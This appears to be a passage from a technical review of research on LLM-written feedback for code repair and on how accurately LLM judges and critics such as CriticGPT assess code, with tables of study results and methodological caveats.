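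A critic that sees the solution can diagnose the fault reliably, but it can also supply the repair, so the comparison does not separate the effect of correct information from that of leakage. The result also does not show that every critic without the solution does harm. GPT-4o-mini was probably weaker than most of the generators it advised, and a stronger critic, or one trained, like CTRL, on the success of revisions, might do better than the minimal message.

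One repair shows how detail can mislead. A program passed too many arguments to a function. When the feedback was the test results, which included the error message about the arguments, the generator removed the extra one. The critique written without the solution raised several other issues, and the generator wrote a more complicated program that still had the original error. The code checker's warning about unused arguments led to only a partial fix.

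Every program in the experiment was faulty, so the minimal message, "the code is wrong," was always true, an advantage it would not have in normal use.

Dai and colleagues used each task's tests both to produce the test-result feedback and to score the repair. This feedback shows failing inputs and expected outputs, so a generator could sometimes pass by treating those inputs as special cases. Part of the gain over the minimal message may therefore come from leaked test answers.

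The mixture combined the test results, the checker's warnings, the minimal message and the critique written with the solution. The repair rate was only 0.7 points higher with the mixture than with that critique alone, and on the real bugs it was 2.0 points lower. Adding other feedback to a good diagnosis therefore helped very little.

More rounds of repair did not make up for poor critiques. In a separate run on CoderEval, the repair rate with critiques written without the solution rose from 31.5% after one round to 34.5% after three, still below the 36.1% reached in one round with the minimal message. With critiques written from the solution, the rate rose from 41.0% to 51.2%.

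### Naming the file, the function or the line

A critique usually combines a location with a diagnosis. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, studied locations alone. They gave GPT-5-mini the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and tested 61 ways of telling it where to look, allowing one attempt per task for each way. They took the locations from the developers' own fixes, so the locations were always correct.

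The three levels were files, program elements (functions, classes and global statements) and lines. The table adds one level at a time, using only the true locations, and ends with the best of the 61 combinations.

| Information given with the bug report | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3.6% |
| Faulty files | 281 | 56.2% |
| Faulty files and elements | 295 | 59.0% |
| Faulty files, elements and lines | 299 | 59.8% |
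| Faulty lines, plus faulty and related files and elements | 317 | 63.4% |

The jump from 3.6% to 56.2% is weak evidence of how much it helps to give the model a location, because in the first condition the model saw no source code and had to edit files it could not read. Every other condition supplied the full text of the faulty files and named them, so no condition tested showing the model the right file without identifying it.

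The finer levels are a cleaner test because they point to code that the model can already see. Naming the faulty elements helped moderately: across the 15 combinations of file and line information, the model solved 9 more tasks on average, or 1.8 percentage points, though the effect ranged from 11 fewer tasks to 20 more.

Naming the exact lines made no difference on average. Across 12 combinations of file and element information, it changed the number of tasks solved by between −12 and +9. Marking up to ten lines on each side as well led to about three fewer solved tasks than marking no lines, and marking the lines that affect the faulty ones, or are affected by them, led to about four fewer. Differences this small could be chance when each task gets a single attempt, but they give no reason to expect a large benefit from line numbers.

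Additional files were more useful. The model solved 291 tasks on average when it saw only the faulty files, and about 305 when it also saw files that another model call had picked as relevant. This increased the text of the files from about 12,000 tokens to 58,000. When a simpler rule added files connected to the faulty ones by imports, the model saw 96,000 tokens and solved only 295 tasks. The model that picked the relevant files had been told the true locations of the faults, so a system in practical use might choose less well.

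Sepidband and colleagues suggest that extra files help the model understand how the code fits together, while line information should only show it where to edit. The best combination fits this explanation, since it paired a broad selection of files and elements with the exact faulty lines. Even that combination left 183 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so finding the fault was not the only difficulty.

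These results differ from those of Tyen and colleagues, who found that giving a model the location of a mistake did help it correct its reasoning. A likely reason is that GPT-5-mini could often work out the faulty line from the bug report and the file, so the location added little. The experiment separates the effect of a location from the effect of extra reading material. It also limits how much leakage of the location can explain, since even perfectly accurate line numbers barely helped. But it did not test wrong line numbers, which could hurt repair more than correct ones help it. This gap matters because models are still unreliable at finding faulty lines in code.

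### Strategy hints that name no location

Advice can also leave out the location and describe only how to approach the repair. Li and colleagues tested this with their partly trained agent for C and C++ projects that fail to compile. They derived three types of hint from the known correct repair. The first contained the repair itself. The second listed the files to change, with approximate lines, and gave the category of error and a general direction. The third described a repair strategy in words.

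They give success rates only for strategy hints, so the experiment does not show whether naming a location would have worked better. Naming a location might have helped more here than in SWE-bench Verified, where the model always had the right file. Nearly half of the correct repairs here changed files that the compiler's error messages did not directly report.

For the main test, another model wrote strategy hints at five levels of detail. It had to leave out all code, line numbers, and names of files, functions and variables. The agent then attempted the same 400 tasks once at each level. A repair counted as successful if the project compiled and a judge found the repair equivalent to the developer's.

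| Hint | Target length | Content | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.5% |
| Level 1 | 60 words | Type of error and general direction | 47.0% |
| Level 2 | 120 words | How to diagnose it and what strategy to use | 49.5% |
| Level 3 | 180 words | Reasoning from the error to the choice of repair | 53.5% |
| Level 4 | 300 words | Three to five steps, with a principle for each | 48.2% |
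| Level 5 | 500 words | Full guide, including checks and common mistakes | 49.8% |

The middle level worked best, with a gain of 9.0 points. Li and colleagues explain that the shortest hints contained too little information, while the longest distracted the agent and caused more "fallback" cases (41 at level 4, compared with 34 at level 3).

Overload explains only part of the difference between Levels 3 and 4 if a fallback is a task that the agent solved without the hint but failed with it, which fits the paper's calculation of net gains. On that definition, Level 3 gained 70 tasks and lost 34, a net gain of 36 over no hint. Level 4 gained 56 and lost 41, a net gain of 15. Of the 21-task difference, 7 came from extra losses and 14 from fewer gains. The longer hints apparently also helped less on tasks that the agent had failed without a hint.

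The decline after level 3 is less certain than the gain over no hint. With 400 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and level 5 did slightly better than level 4. The levels differ in content as well as length, and a reasoning chain and a list of general steps may not be equally useful even with the same number of words.

Leaving out names and code removes the most obvious leaks, but not all of them. One sample hint for a `switch` statement that does not cover every possible value is to add a default branch, which is almost the complete repair even though the hint names no location. Scoring can further favour such hints because the judge compares each result with the same developer repair that the hint came from. With level 3 hints, the share of projects that compiled rose by only 3.4 points, from 88.8% to 92.2%, while the share of repairs that the judge considered equivalent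 rose by 8.0 points.

The experiment therefore shows that feedback can be useful without giving a location, but not how much of the gain a critic would achieve if it had to work out the strategy itself.

### A sentence, a paragraph or some code

In ordinary use, feedback often supplies requirements that the first request left out. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, simulated this by shortening programming tasks to one sentence before giving them to ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user, commenting on each attempt for up to five rounds. It saw the full task and a correct solution but was told not to reveal the exact solution.

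The simulated user wrote one of four kinds of feedback: a sentence, a paragraph, comments on particular lines with replacement code, or a new version of the short task with some of the missing details added. For comparison, the models tried the full task once, and the short task with five rounds of self-critique. The scores are the average percentage of test cases passed.

| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
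|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Short task, self-critique | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Short task, sentence | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Short task, paragraph | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Short task, code | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Short task, new wording | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

On APPS, a set of programming problems, self-critique reached 3.4, compared with 27.1 for a single sentence of feedback per round. Both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, but self-critique had no access to the missing requirements, so most of the gain must have come from information that the generator lacked.

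Paragraphs did better than sentences on all three sets, but that does not show that a longer explanation is better in itself. A paragraph has more room for missing requirements, and for hints from the solution. The averages also hide large differences between models. On LiveCodeBench, several strong models did best with the shortest feedback:

| Model | Sentence | Paragraph | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
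| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2 | 82.1 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.9 | 74.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 19.6 | 28.5 | 52.4 |

Gemma-7B, a much weaker model, depended heavily on code feedback. With that feedback, it scored well above the 34.7% of tests it passed when given the full task. It may have copied parts of a solution that it could not have written itself, which would be leakage even if the simulated user never revealed the whole answer.

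It is less clear why code feedback held back the stronger models. It may have kept them patching a poor first approach when they should have started again, or it may have been less accurate. Pan and colleagues checked whether each message was right about whether the program was correct. On LiveCodeBench, code feedback was right 79% of the time, compared with 88% for sentences and 92% for paragraphs. But on ClassEval, code feedback was right only 77% of the time and still led to the best results, so this measure explains little by itself. A message that correctly identifies a program as faulty can still suggest a bad repair.

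The loop also stopped as soon as a program passed every test. As with an answer key, this meant that revision could not break a correct program.

This experiment can confirm only one of the three explanations, that missing information matters. It varies the length and form of feedback, but the critic always has the solution. Dai and colleagues varied access to the solution, but not the length of the critique. Neither experiment varies both, for example by comparing one-sentence and one-paragraph critiques written with and without the solution.

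### Smaller counterexamples

A counterexample is an input on which the program fails. For the function that should return the numbers 1 to n, the smallest counterexample is n = 1, where it returns an empty list. With n = 1,000, the same error produces a list of 999 numbers. Both inputs are correct evidence of the fault, so comparing repairs based on each one tests the effect of the amount of material in the feedback.

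He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, collected several failing inputs for each faulty program and gave the generator the smallest, the median or the largest. They measured size by the number of tokens in the input, the number of lines of code executed, and the running time. Small inputs worked better than large ones on all three measures, and token count was the best guide overall.

The table averages the results for that measure over three models. The first column of figures shows the percentage of problems solved before the repair, and the others show the gain in percentage points.

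| Problems | Before repair | Largest input | Median input | Smallest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 76.0 | +9.1 | +10.2 | +13.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 36.4 | +5.2 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 10.5 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| HumanEval | 85.8 | +6.1 | +6.5 | +7.0 |
| MBPP | 65.3 | +7.2 | +7.4 | +7.6 |
| SWE-bench | 16.6 | +3.2 | +3.4 | +3.7 |

Having a counterexample mattered more than having the smallest one. The smallest counterexamples beat the largest by 4.1 points on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, 1.8 on the hard ones, and less than one point on each of the other four sets. Smaller inputs also reduced token use, from about 5,700 tokens per attempt to 4,700 with one of the models.

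This is the clearest evidence that more detail is not better in itself. All the inputs expose a failure, and none contains the reference solution. Some uncertainty remains because a program can have several bugs, and a small input may not always reveal the same one as a large input.

A second experiment by He and colleagues kept the failure the same and changed how the feedback described it. One message gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The other described the failure as a violation of a general property the program must satisfy, such as that a sorting function always returns its items in order. In one comparison on hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before the repair, 32.0% after the input-output message and 36.2% after the property message.

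A leaked reference solution is an unlikely explanation here, because both messages start from the same failed public test and the property follows from the task description. The second message adds correct information about the rule behind the expected output. He and colleagues argue that this leads the generator to fix the cause, whereas a single example might lead it to patch only that case. For the example function, "n = 1 should return [1]" could produce a special case for 1 that leaves every other input wrong. "The list must end with n" applies to every input and identifies what is missing without naming a line or supplying the repair.

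## How often is a judge's verdict on code correct?

The best judges of 2025 picked the correct one of two programs about 80% of the time on contest problems. Judges that had to accept or reject a single program often did much worse. On short exercises, three widely used commercial models rejected between 23% and 88% of correct solutions, depending on the model, the exercises and the wording of the prompt.

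Researchers check a judge's verdicts by running the programs on tests or by comparing the verdicts with people's ratings or choices. Tests measure what a program does, but people also care about clarity, length and style, so a judge can disagree with a developer's choice and still be right about which program works.

### Accepting or rejecting a single program

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked models' verdicts on code against test results. Eight models wrote functions for CoderEval, then judged their own functions, one another's and the human-written reference solutions. The set contained 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The judge saw the task description and the function, but no correct solution. To limit errors from unreliable tests, the researchers first removed problems whose reference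 solution failed the tests, and 27 problems where a useless function, such as an empty one, passed them.

GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, was the best of the eight judges:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 35% |
| False rejection rate | 28% | 54% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Cohen's kappa measures how well the verdicts match the test results after allowing for chance:

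kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In Python, GPT-4-turbo accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was only weak evidence that a function worked. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones.

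Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the errors made by all eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had overlooked wrong behaviour. In 32% it lacked knowledge of the surrounding project, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. The results were much the same on functions that need no other project code, so missing context was not the main problem. In a third of the false rejections, the judge cited a fault that did not exist, and in 19% it misread the code.

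GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, although all of them had passed the tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a model than model-written code does. Problem difficulty may also contribute, because the human solutions cover every problem, including those that no model solved, while the correct model-written functions probably come mostly from easier problems. The judge was only negligibly more lenient with its own functions than with those of other models.

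Another experiment used 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted. The researchers made two new versions of each, one with a planted bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but it also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python. Its correct verdicts on the original functions therefore depended partly on how the code was written.

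### Prompts that make judges reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied the effect of asking a judge for more than a verdict. They took more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known bugs. Each task came with a correct solution and a buggy one. Five judges assessed both solutions under three prompts:

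- The first asks only whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no.
- The second also asks for a short explanation.
- The third asks for a yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The table shows the false rejection rates, in percent, on the two larger sets.

| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
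|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

Every judge rejected more correct code when the prompt asked for a fix than when it asked for a verdict alone. Asking only for an explanation raised the rate of these rejections sharply for GPT-4o and Llama but lowered it for Mistral. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. When Jin and Chen ran the third prompt again for a later experiment, Gemini's rate on HumanEval was 25.0% instead of 34.1%, and Claude's was 46.0% instead of 36.0%.

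GPT-4o also became stricter with buggy code, but it already accepted few buggy programs. On MBPP, it accepted 19 when asked only for a verdict and almost none under the longer prompts, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. There were equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, so its overall error rate rose from about 20% to about 44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

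The longer prompts ask for the verdict first, so unless the model reasons before replying, writing the explanation can't have led it to find faults. The request itself must have changed the verdict. One plausible reason is that detailed instructions for what to do after a "no" make a "no" seem expected. The result is therefore not evidence against letting a judge reason before it decides.

Sometimes the judge's explanation contradicted its verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for such cases, including in its own replies. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictory replies, it rejected the program although its explanation supported the program. Gemini's contradictory replies usually accepted the program and then described a defect.

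The false rejection rates may be somewhat too high, because a short task description can allow several behaviours and the reference solution implements only one. The low false acceptance rates may understate how often judges accept incorrect code in real use, because planted bugs are often easier to notice than a capable model's mistakes. On QuixBugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs under two of the three prompts.

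Jin and Chen also tried to correct false rejections by running the original program and the judge's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests, they usually changed the verdict to an acceptance. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, with small increases in false acceptance. However, the procedure runs the benchmark's own tests, and someone who has those would have little need for the judge's verdict, because the tests largely settle whether the program is correct.

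### Choosing between two programs

CodeJudgeBench pairs each correct answer with a faulty one, so the judge needs no threshold for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues built 5,352 pairs from contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The judge chooses between two solutions in 2,103 pairs, between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and between two test cases, only one of which states the right output, in 840. General-purpose judges first write their own solution and then compare the candidates with it.

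The table shows the percentage of right choices, averaged over both orders. Guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Solutions | Repairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 71.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |

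Models trained to reason at length did best. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and was trained specifically to judge. A score of 82% overstates how often a judge knows the answer, because guesses are right half the time. A judge that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer would score 82% by knowing it in 64% of cases.

The difficulty of judging depends heavily on which model wrote the programs. Given only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90.5% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 82.8% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.9% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Both programs in a pair come from the same model, so favouritism cannot explain these differences. A stronger model probably makes subtler mistakes, and the problems it sometimes fails are also harder.

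Choosing among more programs is even harder. Jiang and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred the correct solution in every comparison with a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 81.9% of the problems when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions, but on only 42.5% when judging its own.

Scoring the two programs separately, from 1 to 5, worked less well than comparing them directly. QwQ-32B's scores were fairly reliable when they differed, favoring the correct program in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one in 7.3%, but the remaining 46.6% of pairs were ties. Breaking the ties at random would make it right 69.4% of the time, compared with 76.9% for direct comparison.

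### Order, length and presentation

On CodeJudgeBench, some judges' accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second program, while order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Average accuracy over twelve judges was 70.3% with the generator's code alone, 69.3% with the comments removed from that code, and 71.4% with the generator's whole reply.

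*Bias in the Loop* used the same pairs to test two small Qwen models and an unnamed GPT model as judges. Changing only the order within a pair had opposite effects on the two small judges. On the pairs of solutions, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 61.0% of the time when the correct program came first and 44.3% when it came second. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67.5% and 75.4%. But Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of all cases, and its accuracy figures exclude the rest.

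The experiment then added short notes to the prompt about the tone, origin or level of detail of the two answers, without changing the code. With the most influential note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B almost always chose the program the note favoured. Its accuracy rose to 92.6% when that program was correct and fell to 8.4% when it was wrong.

The GPT model was less easily swayed, but the notes still affected it considerably. It chose the correct solution 80.0% of the time without a note, and between 70.0% and 89.2% of the time with one, depending on the note. On test cases the range was wider, from 61.0% to 84.4%, compared with 77.5% without a note. The researchers tested this judge only with the correct answer first, so a higher score may only mean that the note made it favour the first answer.

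Asking the same question again doesn't reliably expose this kind of error. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 58.6% of the pairs of solutions, little more than the 50% expected from random choice. With the most influential note, this rose to 86.1%, because the judge kept following the note. The GPT model was more consistent without a note, repeating its verdict on 85.1% of these pairs and 69.9% of the pairs of test cases.

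Length has no single effect on a judge's verdict. The GPT judge became less likely to choose the correct solution when a note described it as long and detailed. But *Bias in the Loop* also cites *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which found that redundant code could sway the verdict even when it didn't change the program's behaviour. Judges may react differently to extra code, to a long explanation and to being told that an answer is long.

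### Agreement with developers and human raters

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers who, while at work, had seen two suggestions and picked the one they preferred. It used about 500 pairs of suggestions in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing a selected passage and answering questions in a chat. No tests determined which suggestion was correct.

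Each judge compared every pair in both orders. Among pairs where the judge's verdict stayed the same, the best judge agreed with the developer in 68.1% of completions, 56.1% of edits and 67.4% of chats, compared with 50% by chance. A different judge was best in each setting. Excluding verdicts that changed with the order can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Selene 70B, the best judge on chats, scored only 24.4% over all pairs. A score this far below 50% suggests that the full count treats the changed verdicts as wrong.

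People also disagree with each other. On 30 examples per setting, a majority of other people matched the original developer's choice in 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chats. The best judge's stable verdicts on chats were close to the human rate for chats, though 30 examples are too few for a precise comparison.

To find out why judges and developers differed, Mittal and colleagues had a model mark which suggestion in each pair better met criteria such as clarity or error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, giving each criterion a weight that shows how strongly it predicts which suggestion wins. Across the three settings, the weights of eight criteria differed significantly between judges and developers. In chats, for example, judges put more weight on explanations than developers did, and less on details specific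 to the developer's problem.

Some of these differences don't make a judge worse at assessing correctness. For code completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code did what was required, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In one example, most of the judges with stable verdicts preferred a short loop, while the developer chose a version that spelled out the first case. This mismatch matters if a team wants suggestions its developers will accept, but a team that wants to know whether the code works might prefer the judges' weighting.

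Two other studies found much closer agreement with people, but they compared scores instead of choices. *WebCompass* (2026) tested three judges on 200 samples of website code. Depending on the task, the correlation with human judgements was 0.93 to 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.76 to 0.81 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so a judge that rates everything one point too high can still have a perfect correlation.

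In *DevBench* (2026), the scores given by Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge differed from the average human score by more than two points on 50 of 450 code completions. The judge's score was too high in 31 of these cases. Often the code looked plausible but contained a bug, and in 12 cases the judge gave credit for unrequested additions.

### Changes to a repository and reports by agents

A change to a large project is harder to judge than a self-contained function, because its effect depends on code the judge may not see. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to make this easier by showing the judge the tests. Their judge, Claude 3 Opus, read a patch with one test at a time and predicted, without running any code, whether the patch would pass it. The patches came from an agent's attempts at 300 SWE-bench tasks.

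The predictions were right for 84.8% of the tests. Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 91.6% when passing tests counted as the positive cases. These figures say little about the judge's ability, however, because about 85% of the tests passed anyway. A judge that always predicted "pass" would be right 85% of the time, and its F1 score would be:

2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) = 91.9%

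The judge accepted almost every test, recognizing 98.8% of the passing ones but only 8.3% of the failing ones. Treating its less confident predictions about long tests as failures raised the second figure to only 10.3%.

The judge's predictions also depended on how the patch was shown. In the results above, the judge saw the edits within the full text of each changed function. When it saw only the finished functions, it caught more failures but wrongly predicted failure for 21% of the passing tests, up from 1%.

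Yadavally and colleagues then combined the predictions, rejecting a patch if the judge expected any of its tests to fail. The F1 score for whole patches was 82.1%, well above those of the other methods they tried. This is better than the results for single tests would suggest, possibly because a patch that fails several tests gives the judge several chances to notice a problem.

Judging an agent's report about code is a different task from judging the code itself. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), agents reviewed code for security flaws, and a judge decided whether each report deserved credit for a detection. As judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports about vulnerable code. They disagreed on the other 67, where only Opus gave credit in 35 cases and only Sonnet did in 32.

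This high figure measures agreement between two judges, not correctness, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Matching a report to a known flaw is also much easier than finding the flaw. The choice of judge still affected individual agents' results. GPT-6 Sol gained a net eight detections when Opus was the judge. Opus's own reports gained only one, so there was little sign that it favoured itself. Opus never stated low confidence in a verdict, so its stated confidence would not have helped anyone find the doubtful ones.

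### Why the figures differ

The studies vary in the age of the judge, the difficulty of the code and the source of truth, often all at once:

| Study | Judge | Code | Source of truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo (2023) | Functions from real projects | Tests | Accepts 35–50% of wrong code, rejects 28–54% of correct code |
| Yadavally and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Patches to repositories | Tests | Accepts about 90% of failures on single tests |
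| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Contest problems | Tests | Picks the right answer in 79–85% of pairs |
| Jin and Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Short exercises | Known solutions and bugs | Accepts 1–7% of buggy code, rejects 26–62% of correct code |
| Mittal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Everyday development | Developers' choices | Agrees in 54–68% of pairs with stable verdicts |

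Newer judges are better when the task stays the same. On the same pairs of solutions, Jiang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79.2%. They let the judge work out its own solution and told it that one of the two candidates was better. But a newer judge can still do badly on easier code if the answer format is unhelpful. When Jin and Chen asked for an immediate yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more than half of the correct solutions to MBPP exercises, which are far simpler than contest problems.

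A judge's measured accuracy depends just as much on whether tests or developers determine the right answer. Jiang and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues both tested Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Skywork Critic 70B. When tests determined which solution was correct, Claude led by about 20 percentage points, 79.2% to 59.5%. When developers' choices determined the right answer, Claude led by 4.9 points on completions and 2.7 on chats, and trailed by 2.1 on edits. The abilities that help a judge recognize working code evidently help it much less to predict what a developer will choose.

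## Are the faults that a code critic reports real, and what does it miss?

Most of the faults that a well-filtered critic reports are real, but it misses many others. In GitHub's 2026 tests of its own reviewers, about three quarters of the comments from the most precise version pointed to real issues, and GitHub estimated that this version caught 61% of the issues. A critic that lists every suspicion can find more faults, but developers then have to pick them out from many more false ones.

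### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck. Suppose a judge rejects `list(range(1, n))`, which should return the numbers from 1 to n, because "`range` includes its second argument, so the list is one number too long". The verdict is correct, but the reason is backwards, since `range` excludes its second argument and the list is one number too short. A generator that followed this critique would write `range(1, n - 1)` and lose another number. A test that checks only verdicts would still count the judgement as a success.

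*High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons judges gave for their choices about refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing its behaviour. The study used 146 changes to Java projects. In 84, a developer had moved part of a function into a new function, and in the other 62, a developer had renamed a variable. Two judges compared the old and new versions for clarity and ease of maintenance. ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the new version in 91.8% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%, which the researchers counted as agreement with human reviewers.

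This agreement is weak evidence of good judgement. The sample contained only changes that human reviewers had approved, so a judge that always chose the new version would have scored 100%. The new version was also always the second one in the prompt, so a preference for the second position could have raised the scores. The paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for agreement between the two judges, but its own counts lead to a much lower value. The judges made the same choice in 78.8% of cases, and since both nearly always chose the new version, they would have done so in 76.6% by chance:

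kappa = (0.788 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) ≈ 0.09

Amorim and colleagues then read the judges' explanations in the 33 cases where at least one judge did not choose the new version. In 13 cases the judges ignored code outside the excerpt, in 10 they misread what the code did, and in 8 they mistook tidy formatting or good names for good design. The other two were technical errors. In one case, ChatGPT warned that a new function might lose functionality, although the change only moved repeated checks into one place.

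The researchers conclude that judges often reach the right choice through shallow rules. But they did not examine the 113 cases in which both judges agreed with the human reviewers, so the study has much stronger evidence of poor reasoning behind wrong choices than behind right ones.

### Why longer critiques contain more false claims

Some of a critic's objections are usually better supported than others. Suppose a critic reviews programs that have two faults each on average, and writes up to four comments per program, starting with the one most likely to be right. The comments have a 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, in that order, and each right comment identifies a different fault.

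| Comments per program | Real faults reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 45% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 48% | 95% |

Adding a comment to a critique never lowers recall, but it lowers precision if the comment is less likely to be right than the average earlier comment.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be. It compared a review tool of the same name with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 200 pull requests. Claude Code's longest set of reviews contained 4,580 comments, about 23 per pull request, with 28.9% recall and 7.2% precision. OpenCodeReview discards comments that the changed code contradicts, and its best configuration reached 20.0% recall and 33.9% precision.

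If each correct comment matches one known issue, Claude Code found about 100 more issues than OpenCodeReview but wrote about 3,900 more comments, or roughly 38 extra comments for each extra issue. These results come from the tool's developers. The precision figures may be too low if comments on real but unlisted faults counted as wrong.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to point out problems that people might miss when rating ChatGPT's answers (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Those ratings guide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the chatbot then trains to score well with the reward model. If the raters overlook a bug, training can reward the chatbot for writing it.

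Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example in which a function should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checks whether the file's path starts with that text. CriticGPT quoted this check and correctly identified two ways an attacker could get around it, using a similarly named folder, such as `/safedir2`, or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). But the replacement it suggested, `os.path.commonpath`, fixes only the first problem, because it does not follow links.

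For most of the training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Because the contractors knew what the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. With unmodified code, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in automated tests.

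Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it:

- covered all the clear and serious problems
- caught the known bug
- included invented faults or nitpicks, meaning trivial complaints
- was helpful overall

A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the critic was then trained to score well with it. This training improved bug detection. By a rough extrapolation, getting the same improvement just by using a larger model would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the initial training.

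The researchers also wanted to control the length of the critiques without training the critic again, so they added a search:

1. The program inserts the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times.
2. The reward model picks the best two of the four critiques.
3. The program forces another quotation in each of them, and the critic again writes four versions. This continues for four rounds in total, which produces 4 + 3 × 2 × 4 = 28 critiques.
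4. The program chooses the critique with the highest total score:

total score = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages
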